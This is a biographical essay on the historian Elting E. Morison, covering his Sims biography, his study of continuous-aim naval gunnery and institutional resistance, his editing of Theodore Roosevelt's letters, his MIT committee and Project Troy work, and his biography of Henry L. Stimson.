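# Elting E. Morison: his career from naval history to the study of technology and society at MIT

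## Family, Harvard and the biography of Admiral Sims, 1909–1946

Elting Elmore Morison (1909–1995) was an American historian who spent most of his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and was one of the first scholars to study how institutions respond to new machines. He wrote biographies of Admiral William Sims and of Henry L. Stimson, secretary of state and secretary of war, and edited Theodore Roosevelt's letters. His short study of a change in naval gunnery is still a standard example in writing on management. In the 1970s he led the planning of MIT's Program in Science, Technology and Society (STS), a field that studies science and technology in their social, historical and political settings. The MIT News obituary, *Professor Elting E. Morison dies at 85*, calls him a founder of the program.

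In *Technology and the Human Dimension*, a 1985 interview in *Invention & Technology*, Morison recalled that he had for years been a political historian of the period from 1789 to 1865, and that he became interested in the history of technology when he went to teach at MIT. Before he started there in 1946, however, he had already published a long biography of his father-in-law, Admiral Sims, which dealt with a navy in the middle of a technical upheaval.

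### Milwaukee, New England and Harvard

Morison grew up in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, one of three sons of George Abbot Morison and Amelia Huntley Elmore. His father became vice president of the Bucyrus Erie Company, a maker of excavating machinery. *Elting E. Morison* (Marx, Moses and Hughes, 1996), a set of memorial essays, traces the family to a John Morison who settled in Londonderry, New Hampshire, in 1719; Elting's father moved west as a young man.

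Elting Morison's great-uncle, George Shattuck Morison, was a bridge builder whom the *Dictionary of American Biography* ranked as the leading bridge engineer in America and perhaps in the world. Elting's cousin Samuel Eliot Morison was the Harvard historian who became the Navy's chronicler of the Second World War. The family also included clergymen, and Leo Marx, a historian of American culture who worked with Elting Morison at MIT, later interpreted his career as the product of a family background in both the ministry and engineering.

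Morison graduated from the Loomis School in Connecticut in 1928 and went on to Harvard. According to MIT's obituary, he received his bachelor's degree in 1932 and his master's in 1937. Joan Goodbody's biographical entry, *Morison, Elting Elmore*, gives 1933 for the bachelor's, and some accounts give 1934 for the master's. MIT's dates are the better choice, since the 1985 interview also gives 1932 for his graduation. He taught at St. Mark's and Wooster schools before serving as an assistant dean at Harvard from 1935 to 1937. In June 1935 he married Anne Hitchcock Sims, the admiral's youngest daughter.

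### The admiral

William Sowden Sims (1858–1936) commanded American naval forces in European waters during the First World War, but he had made his name well before that as a critic of his own service. He entered the Naval Academy from Pennsylvania badly prepared and, according to the Naval War College Archives' *William S. Sims papers*, was an average student there. He got most of his education afterwards, largely by teaching himself. *A WWI Naval Officer's Story* (Hone, 2013), a retrospective review of Morison's biography by a former member of the Naval War College faculty, recounts how Sims persuaded the Navy to pay for a year in France, where he learned French well enough to keep it for life. When he was appointed intelligence officer of the cruiser *Charleston*, he had no idea what the job involved, so he defined it himself. He visited foreign warships whenever he could and filled 400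 handwritten pages with reports on the battles of 1894–95 between China and Japan. As naval attaché in Paris he sent home further reports, which Theodore Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the Navy, read with appreciation.

In 1900 Sims joined the *Kentucky*, the Navy's newest battleship, on her way to China. Her officers were proud of her, but Sims was appalled by the size of the openings in the front of her turrets. By his account, four 12-inch shells could have come in together without touching anything, and a man on the quarterdeck could look into the turret and spit down into the powder magazine. Sims explained the blunder by saying that different people in the Navy Department had built the turrets and the guns. His fellow officers were furious with him when he told them this, but after much argument they conceded that he was right.

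On the same station he watched a British captain, Percy Scott, greatly improve his ships' shooting with continuous-aim firing, in which the gunner keeps the gun on the target throughout the ship's roll. Sims urged officials in Washington to adopt the method, without success. In November 1901 he bypassed his superiors and wrote directly to Roosevelt, who was now president. Roosevelt brought him home the next year as Inspector of Target Practice. Sims held that post for six and a half years, and for the last two he was also the president's naval aide.

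In December 1910, while captain of the battleship *Minnesota*, Sims suggested in England that the United States would stand with the British in a major European war, and President Taft reprimanded him. Sent to London in 1917, he pressed Washington to adopt convoys and to build destroyers ahead of larger ships, and he made an enemy of the secretary of the Navy, Josephus Daniels. After the war he refused the Distinguished Service Medal to protest how the Navy gave out its awards. His own account of the naval war, *The Victory at Sea*, won a Pulitzer Prize in 1921. He died in September 1936, fifteen months after his daughter's wedding.

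### Writing from the family's papers

Morison left the dean's office in 1937 and moved to a family home in Peterborough, New Hampshire, where he lived until 1941 and wrote *Admiral Sims and the Modern American Navy*. Houghton Mifflin published the book in 1942, a few months after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor.

The surviving papers show how Morison worked on the biography and how the Sims family was involved. The Naval War College Archives' *Dr. Nathaniel M. Sims collection of Sims and Hitchcock family papers*, a gift from the admiral's grandson, consists largely of four sets of typed copies of Sims's letters. The admiral's widow, his son William and Morison used these copies to assemble his complete correspondence and prepare a full biography. The family made five copies of one set, which covers 1876 to 1925, so that each of the children could have one. Another set, probably arranged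 by Mrs. Sims, is alphabetical by name and subject and has an index.

Mrs. Sims also kept her own working set, which fills 21 folders in the Naval War College Archives' *Transcriptions*. On many of the letters, she noted what a biography should include and what she thought important in her husband's life and career. The remaining set fills 32 folders of annotated *Transcriptions*, dating from 1906 to the weeks after the admiral's death, and the archivists think the handwritten notes in it are most likely Morison's. Morison also wrote to his brother-in-law throughout the project, and the letters in the archives' *Correspondence* file date from December 1937 to April 1942. The catalogue entry describes the resulting book as the first biography of Sims.

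Morison first saw the Navy's quarrels through the letters of Sims, who had started many of them, in a selection that Sims's family had already sorted and marked. Nothing in the archivists' descriptions suggests that the family removed anything, and a widow's view of what mattered is useful evidence, so the family's role does not make the book a sanitised biography. Morison also read more widely, and the 547-page 1968 reprint of *Admiral Sims and the modern American Navy* has six pages of bibliographical references.

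The American Historical Association gave Morison's biography of Sims its John H. Dunning Prize, then awarded every two years for work in American history. The association's list dates the award to 1944.

### What the book argues about reform

The biography covers Sims's working life as a reformer, and in Hone's summary of it, reform appears more political than technical. The 1985 interview introduces the book as an account of how Navy "stand-patters" resisted a new gun technology, but that is only one episode in it, which Morison later made famous on its own.

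Sims won when he had facts that others could check and a patron who could act on them. His complaints from China reached Washington because Rear Admiral George Remey, the commander of the Asiatic Fleet, made sure they did. Roosevelt publicised his gunnery proposals, and Rear Admiral Henry Taylor, who ran the bureau in charge of appointments, secured the inspector's job for him. The fleet's annual gunnery competitions then provided a continuing record of results that no bureau could explain away. He also used these results in a larger dispute. Alfred Thayer Mahan, the best-known naval writer of the age, had publicly opposed a fleet of battleships armed mainly with guns of 12 inches or more. Sims told Roosevelt that the competition of May 1904 had shown big guns to be more accurate than small ones, and the president took his side.

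The same methods failed when a reform would have moved power from one set of officers to another. Sims and his allies, the "insurgents", wanted a senior admiral in Washington with authority over the separate bureaus that built, armed and manned the ships. They cited the *Kentucky*'s turrets as evidence. But fleet commanders wanted to keep control of the fleet, the technical officers did not want their bureaus weakened, and civilians feared for the authority of the secretary of the Navy. A conference that Roosevelt called at the Naval War College in the summer of 1908 settled how the Navy would design its future ships, but not who should run the Navy.

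Sims later applied the method to himself. When he took over the Atlantic destroyer flotilla in 1913, he asked his captains how they would attack an enemy fleet whose position they knew. They could not agree, and he admitted that he did not know either. They worked out a scheme with a dozen or so model ships on his cabin floor, took it to sea and found that much of it was wrong. They kept at it for a year before he offered the commander-in-chief a demonstration. This is probably the best short illustration of the "modern" in Morison's title, which Hone takes to mean a navy in which evidence and experiment count for more than tradition and rank. Hone thinks Morison was right to attach Sims's name to it.

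### Hone's criticisms

Hone judges a military biography by whether it is truthful about its subject, places him in his service, and sets both in the history of their society. He gives Morison high marks on the first and lower ones on the second, because the book does not quite capture all the technical, tactical and organisational changes around Sims. He considers the third the book's biggest weakness. Sims was a figure of the Progressive Era, with its faith in education, efficiency and professional training, and Hone has to supply that setting himself. The book nevertheless won a prize in American history.

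His main complaint is that Morison paid too much attention to Sims and too little to his contemporaries, above all Bradley Fiske. Fiske was an inventor and tactician who produced twenty devices of value to the Navy between 1878 and 1896, and his ideas lay behind the 1915 law that created the post of Chief of Naval Operations. The objection is a serious one. The 12-inch guns of the new battleships could shoot accurately at ranges beyond what their gunners could see. Sims could campaign for such ships, but their guns were of little use without the spotting and range-finding equipment that Fiske was building. A biography that stays close to the campaigner tends to make reform look like a matter of persuading stubborn men, when a good half of the problem was engineering. Fiske also did more than Sims to bring about the central command that the insurgents had failed to get in 1908.

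The family papers are another reason for caution. Morison was writing about technical disputes, some barely thirty years old, and relied heavily on one party's correspondence.

Morison was nevertheless frank about his father-in-law's temper and indiscretion. In the book, Hone finds a Sims who was called the most indiscreet man in the Navy by a member of Taft's cabinet, wrote in 1902 that he wanted the blood of any superior who put saving face above the service, and confessed in 1918 that he had never liked the Navy at all. Morison also shows him badly irritating Daniels, and remarks that "the cheerful crusader rode off in many directions" and did not always succeed. The book's account of who deserves credit for the new gunnery needs checking against other sources, but its account of Sims's character and of how he went about changing the Navy holds up despite Hone's objections.

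### The Navy's historian

Morison served in the Naval Reserve from 1942 to 1946. His work there is easy to confuse with that of his cousin, Samuel Eliot Morison, because each worked on one of the Navy's two large history projects. Early in 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt and the secretary of the Navy, Frank Knox, chose Samuel to write the history of naval operations, which eventually filled fifteen volumes. Elting worked on the second project. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, it grew out of a government-wide programme, directed by the Bureau of the Budget, to document how the war was administered. The Navy brought in Robert Albion, a Princeton historian, in 1943 to run its share of the programme. The U.S. Naval Institute (1947) gives his title as Recorder of Administration.

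Elting Morison worked on Albion's side of the project. *USN Admin Guide 1*, a guide to the histories the project produced, lists the reserve officers who served as principal historians of the major commands, relying on Albion for their names. For the Office of the Chief of Naval Operations, it gives Lieutenant Elting E. Morison. He joined the reserve before the project existed, so he cannot have spent his whole service on it. It is hard to say how much of the finished history is his work, because several officers held these posts in succession and the guide's list of contributors, drawn up in June 1945, is incomplete.

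The assignment still suited Morison, who had written Sims's biography. He was now writing the administrative history of the office that the insurgents had demanded in 1908 and Fiske had helped to create, while that office was running a world war. He left the reserve in 1946 as a lieutenant commander.

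## The Roosevelt letters and the study of naval gunnery, 1946–1954

Morison joined MIT's humanities department in 1946 to teach English as an assistant professor, according to MIT News. Two years later the Roosevelt Memorial Association hired him to direct the Theodore Roosevelt Research Project, which was to publish the president's letters. He already knew of Roosevelt's support for Sims's reforms, and the edition's earlier volumes would cover the years when Sims appealed to Roosevelt.

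Roosevelt wrote about 100,000 letters between the age of ten and his death in 1919, and the edition prints about 6,000 of them. According to the publisher's description of the last instalment, *The Days of Armageddon, 1909-1919* (1954), the editors included the letters needed to show Roosevelt's thought and action in public and private life, and printed each one whole, with comments. Readers therefore depend on the editors' judgement about which letters to leave out. Morison and his colleagues did this sorting themselves, whereas Admiral Sims's family had done much of the sorting of his papers before Morison wrote about him.

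Morison worked on the letters with many colleagues. The catalogue entry for the first volume, *The letters of Theodore Roosevelt* (Morison, Blum and Buckley, 1951), lists him with John Morton Blum, a fellow historian at MIT, and John J. Buckley. By the end, a review by Carleton (1954), *The Letters of Theodore Roosevelt*, credited Morison, Blum, Alfred D. Chandler Jr. and Sylvia Rice. Chandler, who later helped establish business history as a field, was then an unknown graduate student. According to the biographical entry *Chandler, Alfred Dupont*, he came to MIT as a research associate in 1950 and began work on the letters as an assistant editor that year.

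Harvard University Press published the eight volumes in pairs. The first pair came out in 1951, and the second followed on 27 October that year, according to The Harvard Crimson's *University Press Is Publishing T.R.'s 1901-'05 Letters Today* (1951). The third pair came out in 1952 and the last in 1954. Reviewing the final 1,621 pages in *A Constructive Radical*, Time's critic put the research staff at 21 and thought the edition would give future biographers "a fine photographic likeness to go by". The critic wrote mostly about Roosevelt's opinions of other people, which is some evidence for the claim that the letters were a pleasure to read.

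### The turn to technology

In April 1950, a year before the first volumes of the Roosevelt letters appeared, Morison published "A Case Study of Innovation," a seven-page article in the California Institute of Technology's magazine, *Engineering and Science*. The article is about continuous-aim firing, the method that Sims had fought for. Retitled "Gunfire at Sea," it later became the best-known chapter of Morison's 1966 book of essays.

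Thirty-five years later, in an interview with Invention & Technology, Morison called his work on naval gunnery his first technological study and attributed it to MIT. He said one could not live there without noticing how much the work being done shaped the kind of society America was.

That can't be the whole explanation, since the gunnery story was already in his 1942 biography. A 1918 newspaper article, preserved in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, also describes the persistent lieutenant, the shelved reports and the appeal to the White House. His description of himself as a political historian of the years 1789 to 1865 doesn't fit what he had published either, since Sims and Roosevelt were both born in 1858. He may have been thinking of his teaching.

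Morison probably drew the article's material from his biography of Sims and came to its central question through MIT. In the biography, the gunnery dispute is an episode in the life of a man who changed the Navy. In the article, Morison wanted to explain both Sims and the Navy's refusal of something that so plainly helped it to fight, and to learn whether the explanation applied to other people faced with new machines.

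The article opens with a story that has often been retold. After the fall of France in 1940, the British hitched some old field guns to trucks for coastal defence, and an efficiency expert filmed the crews to see whether they could fire faster. Just before each shot, two of the five men stopped work and stood to attention for three seconds. Nobody could say why until an old colonel watched the film and recognised that they were standing as if holding horses. Morison gives no source and admits that the story may not be true. He uses it to illustrate a habit that has outlived its purpose, and takes his evidence from the Navy.

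Morison chose to study a navy for two reasons. First, it resembled "a society that has been placed under laboratory conditions." It was small, strictly ordered and fairly well shielded from outside influences, so an observer could trace the effects of a single change. Second, a gun sight does not change when people argue about it, whereas they can bend Marxism or Freud's ideas to suit themselves, and a historian then has trouble saying exactly what they accepted or refused.

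### Aiming from a rolling ship

Before 1898 a naval gunner, or pointer, estimated the range, usually about 2,800 yards, and turned a small wheel to raise the barrel to the right angle. Then he left the barrel alone, looked along open sights and waited for the ship's roll to bring them onto the target. He could therefore fire no faster than the ship rolled. He also had to decide to fire while the sights were still off the target, because a fraction of a second passed before he pressed the button. The delay differed from man to man, and each pointer learned by long practice how much to allow for his own, so good shooting was a personal knack. Some guns had telescopic sights, but these were fastened to the barrel and recoiled into the pointer's eye when the gun fired.

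Percy Scott, the British captain whom Sims later met in China, found the remedy in 1898 while commanding HMS *Scylla*. During target practice on a rough day, he noticed that one pointer was doing somewhat better than the others. The man was unconsciously working his elevating wheel back and forth to counter some of the roll. Scott decided to train every pointer to do this deliberately. He changed the gear ratio so that the wheel could move the barrel quickly, and remounted the telescope on a sleeve through which the barrel could recoil without moving the sight. For daily practice, he hung a small target in front of the muzzle and had it cranked up and down while the pointer followed it and shot at it with a light rifle fixed in the breech. Within a year the *Scylla* was setting records.

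Morison points out that Scott had invented none of the main parts. Ships had carried rifled guns for forty years, elevating gear for just as long, and telescopes for some years. Scott had thought about gunnery for two or three years without finding the idea, until a seaman showed it to him by accident. Morison borrows Horace Walpole's word "serendipity" for this, and adds that luck and an alert observer would have achieved nothing if other people had not already put the gun, the gear and the telescope on the ship.

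### Thirteen reports and their reception

Sims learned the method from Scott in 1900, altered the gear on his own ship with Scott's help, and had his gun crews making remarkable scores after a few months. Over the next two years he sent Washington thirteen long reports in which he gave the scores of Scott's ships and his own, described the equipment and the training, and explained why most American ships could not yet do the same. The elevating gear on those ships was often too stiff and slow to follow a target through a roll, and their few telescopes had cross-wires so thick that they hid the target.

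Morison divides the official response into three stages, beginning with silence. The Bureaus of Ordnance and Navigation did not believe the figures and filed the reports away, and cockroaches later ate parts of some of them. Sims made his language ruder so that the reports would be dangerous to leave in a file, and he sent copies to other officers in the fleet.

That produced a rebuttal, mainly from the chief of the Bureau of Ordnance. He replied that American equipment was generally as good as British. If the shooting was worse, the men were at fault, and the ships' officers were responsible for training them. He also said that continuous-aim firing was impossible. The bureau had tried it, and five men working the gear of a six-inch gun could not move the barrel fast enough to compensate for a roll of five degrees in ten seconds.

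The bureau had made its test on dry land, at the Washington Navy Yard, where the men had to set a heavy barrel moving, stop it and drive it back. At sea, inertia tends to keep the barrel pointing the same way while the ship rolls beneath it, so the gun pointer has much less work to do. The test therefore measured a different task from the one crews faced at sea. The bureau had also declared impossible something that crews on British and American ships were doing at the time. Its argument about equipment failed too, because Sims was comparing standard American gear with Scott's modified gear, not with standard British gear.

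In the last stage, officers commenting on the reports called Sims a crack-brained egotist and accused him of falsifying evidence. He then wrote to Roosevelt, who brought him home late in 1902 to run target practice.

### What the figures measure

American ships fired 9,500 shots at fairly close ranges in the war of 1898, and 121 hit, or 1.3 per cent. Since the United States won, few people in Washington felt that gunnery needed reform. In 1899 five ships of the North Atlantic Squadron each fired for five minutes at an old lightship 1,600 yards away. In those twenty-five minutes of firing they made two hits, both in the sails. Six years later a single gunner made fifteen hits in one minute at the same range.

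Morison gives a more modest figure for the British and American navies together, an increase in accuracy of about 3,000 per cent, or roughly thirtyfold, in six years. He concedes that this figure doesn't mean much. The lightship comparison is more vivid but no better as a measure of the fleet, because it compares the combined results of five ships with one man's score, surely an exceptional one. Morison also doesn't say how many shots anyone fired in 1899.

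British results show how far the best gunners could exceed the average. An article of about 1902 in the online collection Maritime History of the Great Lakes reports the previous year's prize firing with six-inch guns at a range of nearly a mile. Forty-eight ships averaged almost two hits per gun per minute, while the best individual made eight hits with eight shots. Their target measured 20 feet by 16, about a sixth of the area of the American one, which measured 75 feet by 25. The larger target made hits easier, but the American gunner's shooting was still very good, because half of his fifteen hits landed in a bull's-eye 50 inches square, less than one per cent of the target's area.

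The target practice may not have been good preparation for war. *Training Ranges and Long Range Firing*, printed in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Proceedings* in 1904, quotes critics who called it "trick shooting". The target stood still, a line of buoys marked the course, and no enemy was likely to come as close as 1,600 yards. The 1898 figure comes from battle and the later ones from a range, so they are not directly comparable. When American battleships joined the British Grand Fleet in the First World War, their gunnery was poor. Continuous aim solved the problem of the ship's roll, but long-range fire still needed Bradley Fiske's instruments.

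### Identification and the two remedies

Sims met resistance partly because he was a junior officer 8,000 miles away, criticizing equipment that the men reading his reports had designed. Morison thought another cause mattered far more. He saw a navy as a society built around its weapons, whose members rightly sense that a new weapon will change their lives. In his view, Sims's opponents sensed this correctly even though they were wrong about the gun. After 1903 the gunnery officer, whom nobody had taken very seriously, became one of the most powerful men aboard, and the promotion lists soon reflected it.

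Morison calls this attachment "identification". Some men identified with a device they had made, and so did not look hard at its defects. Others identified with the way of life they had grown up in. In the most original part of the article, he applies the word to the reformers as well. Sims wanted better gunnery, but he was also a middle-aged lieutenant standing watches on a ship with nowhere much to go, and he enjoyed the revolt. By demanding "scalps", he made it hard for a self-respecting opponent to give way without looking weak. Fiske put a telescopic sight on a ship in 1892 and sketched the idea of continuous aim, but when his commanding officer condemned the sight, he turned to designing a range-finder. Morison suggests that Fiske took his pleasure from the design and lacked Sims's drive to force it on the service.

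Morison drew a comparison with the steel industry. Between 1864 and 1871, ten American companies took up the Bessemer process, a new way of making steel in bulk. Nine hired experienced workmen from England and at first did better. The tenth, the Cambria Company, trained Pennsylvania farm boys, and by the end of the 1870s it was well ahead of the others. Morison explains that the process kept changing, and that the English workmen, unlike the farm boys, had already mastered a craft and resented each change to it.

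This neat example is weak evidence because it compares only one firm with nine, and the article does not consider whether Cambria had better managers, cheaper ore or a better plant. Morison later gave plant design much of the credit for the industry's efficiency. In the 1985 interview he praised the engineer Alexander Holley for joining converter, mills and transport into a single system.

He drew two tentative remedies from this. The first is for any group, such as a family, factory or school, to define its larger purpose and make sure every member knows it, so that loyalty to the whole outweighs loyalty to a part. The second is for people to identify with the process of adapting. Morison borrowed the phrase "adaptive society" for a community that can take what is useful from change without losing its continuity. He thought Elizabethan England and the early Roman republic had come close.

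Morison's first remedy does not fit his own case very well. Everyone in the dispute already believed in defending the country, and the Bureau of Ordnance could have believed in it more strongly and still trusted its test. A trial on a rolling ship, with both sides present, would have settled the matter. The second remedy describes a temperament more than a policy, and Morison does not say how a society might acquire it.

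### Niblack and the case for the Navy

Morison drew his broadest conclusion from Roosevelt's part in the story. In his account, the deadlock broke only when someone outside and above the naval society forced a change. He quoted Alfred Thayer Mahan's opinion that no military service can reform itself, and wondered uneasily whether the same was true of any society. His conclusion depends on the Navy having been as closed as he describes, with Sims acting "almost alone among his brother officers" against virtually all of its leaders.

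The article does not mention Albert Niblack. He was Sims's friend and predecessor as inspector of target practice, a post the Navy gave him in 1901, according to a biographical note of the period in Maritime History of the Great Lakes. He used what he learned there to write a paper, "Tactics of the Gun". Blackley (2023), in *Laying the Groundwork for Sims*, calls him the Navy's first inspector of target practice and a driving force in its modernisation, and says Sims's fame has obscured his role. The study compares the two men's approaches and their dealings with their superiors and Roosevelt's administration, according to the introduction in the Naval War College Review (2023).

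Other evidence supports this. Rear Admirals Remey and Taylor, who helped Sims from inside the service, are also missing from the 1950 article. In the printed discussion of Niblack's *The Elements of Fleet Tactics* (1906), Fiske said that the writings of "Sims and Alger" had made the Navy aware of its bad gunnery, so by his account Sims had at least one partner. The Theodore Roosevelt Center's *Brief summary of Lieut. Sims' criticisms contained in his reports* (1901) describes a digest of the reports dated 17 December 1901, so somebody was reading them closely a year before Sims came home. The digest is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sims's letter to Roosevelt the month before may have prompted it.

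Morison did not compare how quickly the British and American navies responded. Scott despised the Admiralty, yet in August 1901 its spokesman told the House of Commons that the fleet was following Scott's method of training and that the Admiralty had ordered a large number of sets of his aiming apparatus (Hansard 1901). That was about three years after the rough day on the *Scylla*. The Americans, who had British results to learn from, took about two years from Sims's first lessons to his appointment. Neither navy looks especially slow, although a minister's assurance does not prove what happened on the ships, and a question in Parliament is itself outside pressure.

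Some details also suggest that Morison shaped the story for effect. He says Sims took over as "engineer of the revolution" six years after Fiske's 1892 sight, which would be 1898, two years before Sims met Scott. He also quotes Sims as willing to let "those holding views different from mine" go on living. In Hone's quotation of the same letter, Sims says this only of those "honestly" holding such views, and without that word he sounds much wilder.

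If Blackley is right, the picture of a lone reformer facing a united Navy is wrong, and the idea that no society can reform itself loses its main support. Roosevelt would then have backed one side in a divided Navy and sped up a change that had already begun. His intervention would still be important, since Niblack had held the inspector's post without ending the dispute, but it would be much more ordinary than reform imposed from outside.

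Most of the rest of Morison's account does not depend on who deserves the credit. Scott combined old devices after a lucky observation, and the bureau tested the gun on dry land. The resistance was also real. The 1906 discussion contains a rebuke to officers who had "opposed and belittled the target practice movement". Morison's explanation of their motives is harder to judge, because he quotes Sims's private letters at length and none of theirs. A bureau chief who trusted a bad experiment may have been protecting a way of life, or may just have been wrong about the physics.

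A comparison with Niblack might even strengthen the point about rebels. Morison believed that Sims's combativeness had caused a good deal of bitterness in the Navy, but he had no milder reformer to compare him with. Niblack was working for better gunnery in the same years, and how far he got is the best available test of whether reform required Sims's methods.

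## Stimson, industrial history and the case for changing universities, 1949–1972

While editing Theodore Roosevelt's letters, Morison also helped MIT decide what kind of institution it should be after the war. A faculty Committee on Educational Survey, chaired by Warren K. Lewis, began work in February 1947. In December 1949 it delivered its findings with those of two auxiliary committees, one on general education and one on the staff's working environment. People often call the three sets of findings together the Lewis report, and MIT says many consider them the founding documents of its modern undergraduate education.

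### The Lewis report

Joel Moses, MIT's provost, told the 1995 colloquium in Morison's memory that Morison had been a principal author of the report, and attributed much of its influence to the majesty of his writing. The signatures in the published text (MIT, 1949) support a smaller claim. Morison signed for the Committee on Staff Environment, with six colleagues who included the physicist Victor Weisskopf, the electrical engineer Jerome Wiesner and the chairman, W. Rupert Maclaurin. He did not sign the report on general education, which made the detailed case for more humanities teaching. Lewis's main committee treated the staff committee as a separate body and rejected its proposal that department heads serve renewable five-year terms.

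Moses never knew Morison and was speaking forty-six years after the event. He also remembered the report as keeping the requirement of one humanities or social science subject a term, when it urged an increase from eight subjects to ten over four years. Morison may well have helped with the main report, since he taught English and wrote so well that he was an obvious person to ask. But the staff committee's part is the safest guide to his views, though he was one of its seven authors.

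The committee's seven members had to work out what would improve conditions for teaching and research. They read the faculty's answers to questionnaires and talked for nearly two years. Staff and students had complained that MIT was cold and felt like a factory, where people kept office hours and then commuted home. The committee wanted small classes, faculty housing near the campus, freer summers and leave every seventh year. It did not want MIT to become a general university, but it thought a school for science and engineering alone could no longer deal with the technological problems of the time, because technology had too great an effect on society.

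The committee worried most about money and secrecy. Government and industry sponsored most of MIT's research, and the budget for sponsored work exceeded the whole cost of education. The committee welcomed this support as long as the staff chose and directed the work. If sponsors chose it, MIT's laboratories would in effect become industrial development laboratories. The committee considered secret research worse. At least two large secret programmes were under way, and it wrote that the people in them were "no longer teachers and students of an educational institution." It accepted that the national interest might sometimes require such work, provided that MIT recognised each exception as a loss to education.

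The committee was much happier with projects that brought different specialists together. Its example was the Lexington Project, a summer study for the Atomic Energy Commission. About half of the project's staff came from six MIT departments, and the committee thought they had gained a good deal from having to solve a hard problem together.

MIT soon acted on one of the report's main proposals. In December 1950 it announced a School of Humanities and Social Studies, equal in standing to the schools of science, engineering and architecture, with John Burchard as its dean (MIT, 1950). James Killian, MIT's president, stressed that MIT was not creating a college of liberal arts.

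### Project Troy

Morison had by then joined a secret project himself. The Soviet Union was jamming the Voice of America, the American government's foreign radio service, and in 1950 the State Department asked MIT for help. According to an academic account quoted on the blog Cold War Vignettes (2026), James Webb, the under secretary of state, took the request to Killian. Burchard led the resulting summer study, Project Troy. Its members included Wiesner, the physicist Edward Purcell, the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn, the psychologist Jerome Bruner and the economist Max Millikan. The historian Thomas Hughes, another speaker at the 1995 colloquium, credited Morison with a leading part in it.

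The group soon decided that it had the wrong question. Its members explained in the excerpts from their report to the secretary of state, Project Troy (1951), that "no such isolated study of radio would meet the real issue." Getting a signal past the jammers was of little use unless somebody had worked out what to broadcast, to whom and why. They concluded that an information programme could fully succeed only if the government coordinated it with its use of political, economic and military power.

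In a memorandum for Killian, Morison wrote that Troy had not changed the course of history, or even the State Department's policy. He valued it because the people who took part received "the best possible liberal education for the world they were living in." He thought it showed how universities might develop in a culture shaped by technological change.

He was probably too modest about Troy's effects. A State Department official advised Paul Nitze, the head of policy planning, that nearly all the report's principles for political warfare were worth adopting, though this advice did not amount to a change of policy. Troy also led to MIT's Center for International Studies, which the Central Intelligence Agency funded, according to Cold War Vignettes.

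Troy was a flawed model for universities because its report was top secret, a problem Morison's own committee had described the year before. The liberal education Morison admired went to established scholars, who could not freely discuss the work with their colleagues or teach it to undergraduates. They could still meet openly, and did so for supper on the first Friday of each month at the St. Botolph Club. Bruner thought Troy the best club he had ever belonged to. He described Morison as the group's spiritual "convenor", who could always be relied on to raise what Bruner called the central moral dilemma of MIT, the relation between power and knowledge.

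### Industrial history

Morison's next post gave him a formal reason to study that relation. MIT had recently set up a School of Industrial Management, which The Harvard Crimson's *2nd New MIT Non-Scientific School Named* reported as part of the institute's move beyond strictly scientific fields. In February 1953 MIT (1953) announced that Morison would join the school in July to direct a new programme in industrial history. He joined as an associate professor, the rank he already held in the humanities, although later accounts call him professor from the start.

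The dean, E. P. Brooks, wanted the programme to concentrate on the United States and above all on technological change: what causes it, what speeds or slows it, who helps or resists it, and how a society sorts good changes from bad. These are the questions of Morison's 1950 article on naval gunnery, applied to a whole economy. Morison also wanted to know how science, technology and production had depended on one another, how industry had found and trained its leaders, and what those leaders had hoped for and feared. He proposed to ask, too, what industry "is like to live in" and how it looked from outside.

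The programme was enormous for one historian, and it suited him less well than it might seem. In a 1985 interview with Invention & Technology, he said he enjoyed small cases, such as a ship, a machine or a procedure, in which he could isolate a reasonably full range of human responses. The press release is a statement of intentions, issued before he had taught any of the programme. The 1995 MIT News obituary describes the programme in almost the same words, so it adds little about what happened in his classroom.

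### The life of Henry L. Stimson

His largest book from these years was *Turmoil and Tradition*, a 686-page political biography published by Houghton Mifflin in 1960. Joan Goodbody's entry *Morison, Elting Elmore* describes it as the book he liked most.

Henry L. Stimson (1867–1950) held office on and off for four decades. He grew up in his grandparents' house in New York after his mother died, went through Andover, Yale and Harvard Law School, and joined the law firm of Elihu Root, a future secretary of war and of state who became his model. Theodore Roosevelt made him United States attorney in New York in 1906, where he won important cases against business trusts. He was a hopeless candidate for governor in 1910, when opposition newspapers called him "the human icicle." After that he held only appointed posts, including Taft's secretary of war, governor-general of the Philippines under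 Coolidge, and Hoover's secretary of state. In 1940, when he was 72 and seven years out of office, Franklin Roosevelt brought him back to run the War Department.

Morison's subtitle promises a study of Stimson's "Life and Times", and the two parts of the main title fit together in the same way. *Dire And Diabolical*, in American Heritage, judged the book first-rate and praised it for examining the period that had produced Stimson. He came of age in the Gilded Age, which had a reputation for greed, but his social class taught its sons to feel responsible for the public good. As a teenager he complained of the materialism around him, and he chose the law because he hoped it would let him use his strength and influence rightly. On this reading, his long public service owed as much to inherited values as to ambition. He applied the same fixed code to each crisis, including some that nobody could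 have foreseen when he learned it.

The hardest of those crises was the atomic bomb. Stimson oversaw its development and then, on a committee's advice, recommended its use to President Truman. Morison traces the recommendation to Stimson's experience in the early 1930s, when as secretary of state he had tried to stop Japan's conquest of Manchuria with no force behind him. His one lasting contribution was a doctrine that the United States would not recognise gains made by war, but it had no practical effect. He later said that he and Hoover had been working for peace "when we didn't have any weapons to compel peace." Morison writes that Stimson had learned what follows when a government renounces available power "as an instrument of policy." In 1945 he had "an available force commensurate with the apparent needs of the occasion", and he decided it should be used.

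This is a persuasive account of Stimson's thinking, and it does not make the decision look easy. In his diary Stimson called the weapon "the dreadful" and "the diabolical", and he warned afterwards that another war would end civilisation. The account is weaker on the choice itself. In 1932 Japan was advancing and the United States had nothing to threaten it with. By the summer of 1945 Japan was close to defeat, and the question was whether to destroy cities. Critics of the bombing dispute whether the force was "commensurate", so the word cannot settle the matter. Morison's "apparent" suggests that he saw the difficulty.

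Some thirty years later, a critic reviewing Godfrey Hodgson's life of Stimson in The New York Review of Books still rated Morison's biography as more thorough and better researched. But the critic pointed out that Stimson's estate had authorised Morison's book and paid for part of it, and that Morison had largely ignored Stimson's racial and ethnic prejudices. Stimson had once advised against giving money to Columbia University partly because of "the tremendous Jewish influence" there. In 1932 he told Franklin Roosevelt that he doubted a new Haitian government would last, and asked whether Roosevelt knew of any self-governing black community that had been stable.

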